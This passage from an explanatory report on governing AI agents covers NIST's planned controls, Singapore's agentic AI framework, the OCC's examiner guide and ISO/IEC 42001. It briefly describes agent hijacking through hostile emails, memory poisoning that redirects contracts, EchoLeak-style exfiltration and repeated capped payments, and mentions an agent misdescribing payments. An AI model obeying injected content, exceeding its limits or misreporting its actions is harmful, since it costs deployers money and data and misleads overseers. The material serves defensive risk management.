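Other requests show how much detail an overlay would need. Cognition AI, which makes the coding agent Devin, wanted agents to run in virtual machines instead of containers, because containers share the core of the host's operating system. NIST's outline already proposes the control "process isolation" (SC-39), but the name doesn't specify which isolation method is strong enough.

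Researchers at Princeton raised the issue of reliability, which a security catalogue covers only in part. They argued that critical infrastructure needs reliability of between 99.9% and 99.999%. If the office assistant made 300 tool calls a day and these figures applied to each call, the lower standard would allow about one failure every three days, and the higher one about one every 11 months. The lower standard might be acceptable for calendar entries but not for payments.

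NIST also used the request to shape a wider programme that it launched in February. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes the programme as support for industry-led standards, work on open protocols that let agents operate together, and research into agent security and identity. As of early December, there is no sign of the "Interoperability Profile" that the Cloud Security Alliance's research lab expected from NIST.

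### Extending or replacing the existing frameworks

Most filers wanted NIST to extend what it already has, and NIST seems to agree. "It's not a rip and replace," Pillitteri said of the planned guidance in May, according to Washington Technology. The practical case for this approach is strong, because an organisation that already uses SP 800-53 has staff who know the controls and a process for assessing them. If agents had a separate system, the organisation would have to maintain both.

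The number of filers on this side is weaker evidence that extension will work, because many of them have reasons to prefer keeping the existing frameworks. They sell security products or have already paid to comply. Wallsten and Oh Lam also note that several companies promote their own approaches to agent identity. If NIST adopted one of these as its standard, competitors would have to design their products to fit it.

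Some filers wanted NIST to do more. The Future of Life Institute (2026) urged it to address "deeper security and trustworthiness issues" and expects that doing so would make people more willing to adopt agents. Marina Piller (2026), the founder of Experiential AGI, went further, arguing that access controls around the edge of a system are "structurally insufficient" for agents that work across time, tools and services. She proposes making the relationship between human and machine the basic unit of security.

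Memory poisoning supports her criticism. When the assistant saves a false address and sends a contract there weeks later, it has permission for each step, so a control that checks each access separately would not detect the attack. But this is a better argument for tracking where information came from, which a revised AC-4 could require, than for abandoning the catalogue. An assessor can check whether a saved address has a recorded source, but it is much less clear how they would test a relationship.

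To extend existing controls to agents, NIST needs to state where each one stops working. If an agent overlay included SI-10 (input validation) without such a warning, a company could filter incoming mail, list agent hijacking as a controlled risk, and still leave its assistant able to send the company's contracts to anyone.

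## Agent rules in Singapore and in US bank supervision

While companies wait for NIST's agent overlay, two other public bodies have published guidance on agents. Singapore's government released a framework in January 2026 for any organisation that deploys agents there. In November, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, published a guide for its own examiners. Neither text binds the companies that run agents. But a bank's examiner can ask how it manages its agents, while most companies that use an agent as an office assistant have no examiner.

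### Singapore's four steps

Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development and information, launched the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 22 January 2026. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) developed it from a 2020 general AI framework, according to the ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026). The ministry calls the new framework the first in the world with comprehensive guidance for companies that deploy agents. The Berkeley profile followed a little over three weeks later.

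Human Resources Online's *New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI to guide Singapore organisations* summarises the framework as four steps:

1. Assess the risks and limit the agent's powers.
2. Make people accountable at critical points.
3. Apply technical controls throughout the agent's life cycle.
4. Use transparency and training to help end users take responsibility.

A threat model belongs in the first step. The voluntary framework doesn't require one, but it is hard to choose sensible limits without knowing what could go wrong. Suppose a company gives the office assistant read-only access to mail and shared files, and considers the risk bounded because the assistant can't send or change anything. Copilot could also only display answers, but EchoLeak still got data out through an image in an answer. A team with a threat list would look for every way data could leave, and would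 block outside images as well.

If the company later lets the assistant pay suppliers, it also has to limit the total paid each day. With only the $400 cap on each payment, a hijacked assistant could still spend $20,000 overnight by making 50 payments.

The second step also becomes more demanding. When the assistant has read-only access, the critical point usually comes when the employee herself acts on a summary or forwards it. Once the assistant can pay, the critical point comes before the money leaves, and the company has to name someone to approve or refuse the payment. Under the third step, the company's tests would have to include false invoices and changed bank details as well as attempts to extract files.

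### Who answers for the agent

The framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for their agents' actions, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. The framework applies whether they build their own agents or use somebody else's. A company whose assistant pays a fraudster therefore can't avoid accountability by blaming the model's developer, though it may be able to recover part of the loss under its contract.

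This leaves most of the responsibility with the deployer, which knows the agent's permissions best but has little control over the model. The developer knows how the model behaved in tests and when a new version is coming. A deployer that wants this information should ask for it in the contract, before it lets the agent make payments.

The employee's share is smaller and depends on what the company tells her. For the read-only assistant, she needs to know which files it can read and that its summaries can be wrong. For payments, she also needs to know which details to check and whom to call if she approves a bad payment.

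Training her may not be enough. Fintech News Singapore reports that IMDA lists automation bias among the risks, which means trusting a system too much because it has been reliable. If the assistant prepares ten payments a day and gets one in 500 wrong, the employee will see an error about once every ten working weeks. By then she has approved hundreds of correct payments and has little reason to expect a wrong one. This gives a company that relies on her approval another reason to test that approval with planted errors.

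### The guide for US bank examiners

The OCC published *Super Intelligence: Supervisory Framework* on 4 November 2026. It covers ordinary banking uses of AI, including credit decisions, payments and customer service. The OCC considers it most relevant to generative models and agents, because the principles in its *Model Risk Management* (April 2026) apply to other AI models. The OCC used AI to help prepare the guide, and a person reviewed and approved the text.

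The OCC's guide has sixteen components in six "pillars": purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, lists what a bank may document under purpose before deployment and after a material change. The records include what the agent should and shouldn't do, who or what may start it, which data and systems it may access, what actions it could take, and when a person has to review its work or suspend it.

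Such a record is a detailed answer to the threat modeller's question "What are we working on?" The guide's cybersecurity component comes closer to the question "What can go wrong?" Under that component, a bank may treat an agent's permissions and tools as part of its *attack surface*, the set of places where an attacker could try to get in. An examiner could reasonably ask how a stranger might exploit the assistant's mail tool, even if the bank has never had an incident.

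### How the guide grades risk

The OCC gives an example of how to sort uses of AI into risk tiers and define each tier. A use's tier may depend on the possible consequences, the degree of human oversight and the "transfer of agency", meaning how much of a decision passes from people to the agent. It doesn't depend on how advanced the technology is. The OCC notes that a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafting.

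Suppose the employee with the office assistant works in a bank's purchasing department. The table compares two versions of her assistant on seven of the factors that Morrison Foerster lists. The entries are judgements about this example.

| Factor | Read-only assistant | Assistant that can also pay |
|---|---|---|
| Consequence of a bad decision | A misleading summary | Money goes to the wrong party |
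| Reversibility | She can reread the original, but nobody can undo a leak | The bank may not recover the payment |
| Customer and financial impact | Mainly leaked data | Leaked data and direct losses |
| Autonomy | Searches and answers when asked | Chooses a supplier's offer and pays for it |
| Data sensitivity | High if it can open customer files | The same |
| Permission scope | Reading mail and files | Reading, plus orders of up to $400 |
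| Interdependencies | Mail and file search | The purchasing agent and the payment service as well |

The other two factors, explainability and provenance, hardly change, because the model is the same in both versions. The new permissions create nearly all the additional risk. The assistant would probably rank higher once it could pay, although perhaps not by much while the limit is $400. Removing its access to customer files could reduce the overall risk more than removing its ability to buy sample boxes.

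This way of grading accounts for possible harm, which the Berkeley profile's autonomy levels mostly leave out, but it requires more judgement. Two banks could list the same facts about an assistant and still put it in different tiers, because one worries most about customer data and the other about payments. Such disagreements matter less to an examiner who wants to understand one bank than to someone comparing many.

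### Human control, vendors and testing

The OCC distinguishes two forms of human control. A *human in the loop* reviews and approves an output or action before it takes effect. A *human on the loop* actively monitors the agent and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. According to Morrison Foerster, a bank may base the level of human involvement on factors such as consequences, autonomy, reversibility and operating volume.

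Monitoring would normally be enough for the read-only assistant. Someone in the security team could watch for unusual searches and cut off its access. Payments are harder to reverse, so the employee should approve each one first, which is manageable at the volume she handles. If an agent made 2,000 payments a day, reviewing each for one minute would take more than 33 hours, the full working day of at least four people. The bank would probably have to approve only unusual or large payments in advance and monitor the rest, perhaps with a short delay before money leaves so that the person monitoring has time to stop a payment.

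The OCC groups vendor risk with testing, documentation and internal audit under assurance, the pillar concerned with evidence that controls still work. This suits agents well, because a vendor's model or tool may have changed since the bank approved the vendor. Morrison Foerster notes that a bank may adapt its model reviews when it relies on outside or continuously updated models, and may revisit privacy when the model, provider, data or purpose changes. If the booking firm in the earlier example hired a different company to run its tool, the bank would have a reason to review the tool again, even if the employee noticed no change.

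The guide also covers outside agents that use a bank's channels, such as a customer's AI assistant that logs in to pay a bill. NIST's identity project has postponed work on agents from untrusted outsiders, but banks may not be able to wait. Although a bank can't inspect the customer's agent or train its user, it can limit what any login may do and require confirmation from the customer's phone before money goes to a new payee.

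How much testing is needed, and how independent the testers should be, may depend on how much is at stake. For the read-only assistant, the bank could have its own staff send hostile emails to try to extract confidential files. Before the assistant is allowed to make payments, people who didn't build it should also test whether it can exceed its daily limit, pay an unlisted supplier or misdescribe a payment to the employee. The bank should repeat these tests after each change to the model.

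### What an examiner can do with it

The guide gives examiners no new powers over banks. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the guide sets no supervisory expectations or enforceable standards, and that banks needn't use it to assess themselves. Examiners also shouldn't treat AI as a separate category of risk. They can use the guide to decide what to ask, but must rely on their existing powers to act on the answers.

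OCC narrowed those powers in August 2026. An examiner's main formal tool short of an enforcement action is a *matter requiring attention*, a finding that the bank is supposed to correct. Under the procedures that OCC (2026) describes, an examiner can issue one in two situations:

- The bank's practice is contrary to generally accepted standards of prudent operation, and it has materially harmed the bank's financial condition, could reasonably be expected to do so, or presents a material risk of loss to the fund that insures deposits.
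- The bank has actually violated a banking or banking-related law or regulation.

The OCC intends to use the second ground only for substantive violations. It has proposed a rule specifying which violations can support such a finding, according to Arnold & Porter's *OCC and FDIC Overhaul Bank Supervision, MRAs, and Enforcement Framework* (2026).

A missing threat model would rarely meet this standard by itself. If a hijacker placed 100 false orders of $400 each through the office assistant, a bank with $1 billion in capital would lose $40,000, or 0.004% of its capital. But if an agent could release customer transfers of $5 million each, 100 false transfers would equal half the bank's capital. An examiner who found that nobody had considered how an attacker might misuse that agent would have a much stronger case, even before any loss.

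This test is less suited to harm to customers. If the read-only assistant leaked 10,000 customers' records, the customers could suffer badly while the bank's finances barely changed. The examiner would then probably need to show that the bank had broken a law. OCC's guide grades an agent partly by its impact on customers, so an agent can be rated high-risk even when the examiner has no grounds for a formal finding.

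For lesser weaknesses, examiners can make a *supervisory observation*. The OCC does not expect the bank to correct the weakness or tell its board about it, and examiners are not allowed to ask for an action plan or track whether the bank responded. An examiner could therefore tell a bank that its payment agent needs a threat model, but couldn't track whether the bank wrote one.

The OCC wants examiners to concentrate on material financial risks instead of policies, process and documentation. This has some merit, because a bank that writes a threat model only to satisfy an examiner may produce a long document that nobody uses. The Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat disagrees, and Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports a call for regulators to scrap the new limits because they could obstruct the oversight needed to stay ahead of AI-enabled risks.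 The August test does let examiners act on reasonably foreseeable harm before a loss occurs. But for a new kind of agent with no record of losses, someone has to work out what harm is foreseeable, and without a threat model the examiner may have little evidence to cite.

Banks still have reasons to prepare. PYMNTS's *What Banks Can Do to Prepare for OCC Scrutiny of AI* (2026) reports that Alexander Boyd, a lawyer at Polsinelli, advises banks to document what AI tools may do, what customer data they can reach and who can shut them down. He also advises banks to review vendor contracts and incident plans, especially where agents can change account records or carry out transactions. A bank that can't answer questions about these matters may face a longer examination, even if the examiner never issues a formal finding.

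### Voluntary and supervised use

The AI RMF and Singapore's framework are written for organisations that use AI, while the OCC's guide is written for bank examiners. The next table compares all three.

| | NIST AI RMF | Singapore's framework | OCC's guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Nobody; any organisation may use it | Nobody has to follow it, but deployers answer for their agents under other law | Examiners may use it; OCC doesn't expect banks to |
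| How risk is graded | By probability and magnitude, on a scale the organisation chooses | The organisation assesses the risk and limits the agent's powers | By consequences, transfer of agency and human oversight, with illustrative tiers |
| Is a threat model required? | No | No | No |
| What happens if there is none | No penalty; tests may miss threats that nobody mapped | No penalty under the framework; the company remains accountable for any harm | Perhaps an observation; a formal finding only if the August test is met |

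A company that applies the AI RMF or Singapore's framework on its own may learn that it is missing a threat model only from an incident, a customer or a lawsuit. In a bank, an examiner may notice first, though examiners have limited power to make the bank respond. The OCC wants examinations to reflect how material a use is, so an examiner might never look at the read-only assistant but probably would look at an agent with broad authority over customers' payments.

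A company without an examiner can pay for an outside audit instead. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to manage its AI. A certification body can audit the organisation against the standard and issue a certificate, which NIST doesn't offer for the AI RMF. The standard requires organisations to assess and treat AI risks and keep records of both, but it doesn't prescribe a method, so a threat model can serve as part of the evidence. An auditor could pick agent hijacking from the office assistant's threat list and trace it to the risk register, the restriction on outgoing mail, the latest test results and the head of purchasing, who accepted the remaining risk. If the company added the translation tool in March but last updated its threat model in January,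 the auditor could question whether its procedure for changes works. The certificate covers the management system, not the agent's resistance to attack, so a customer who wants to know how often hostile emails succeed would still have to ask for the test results.
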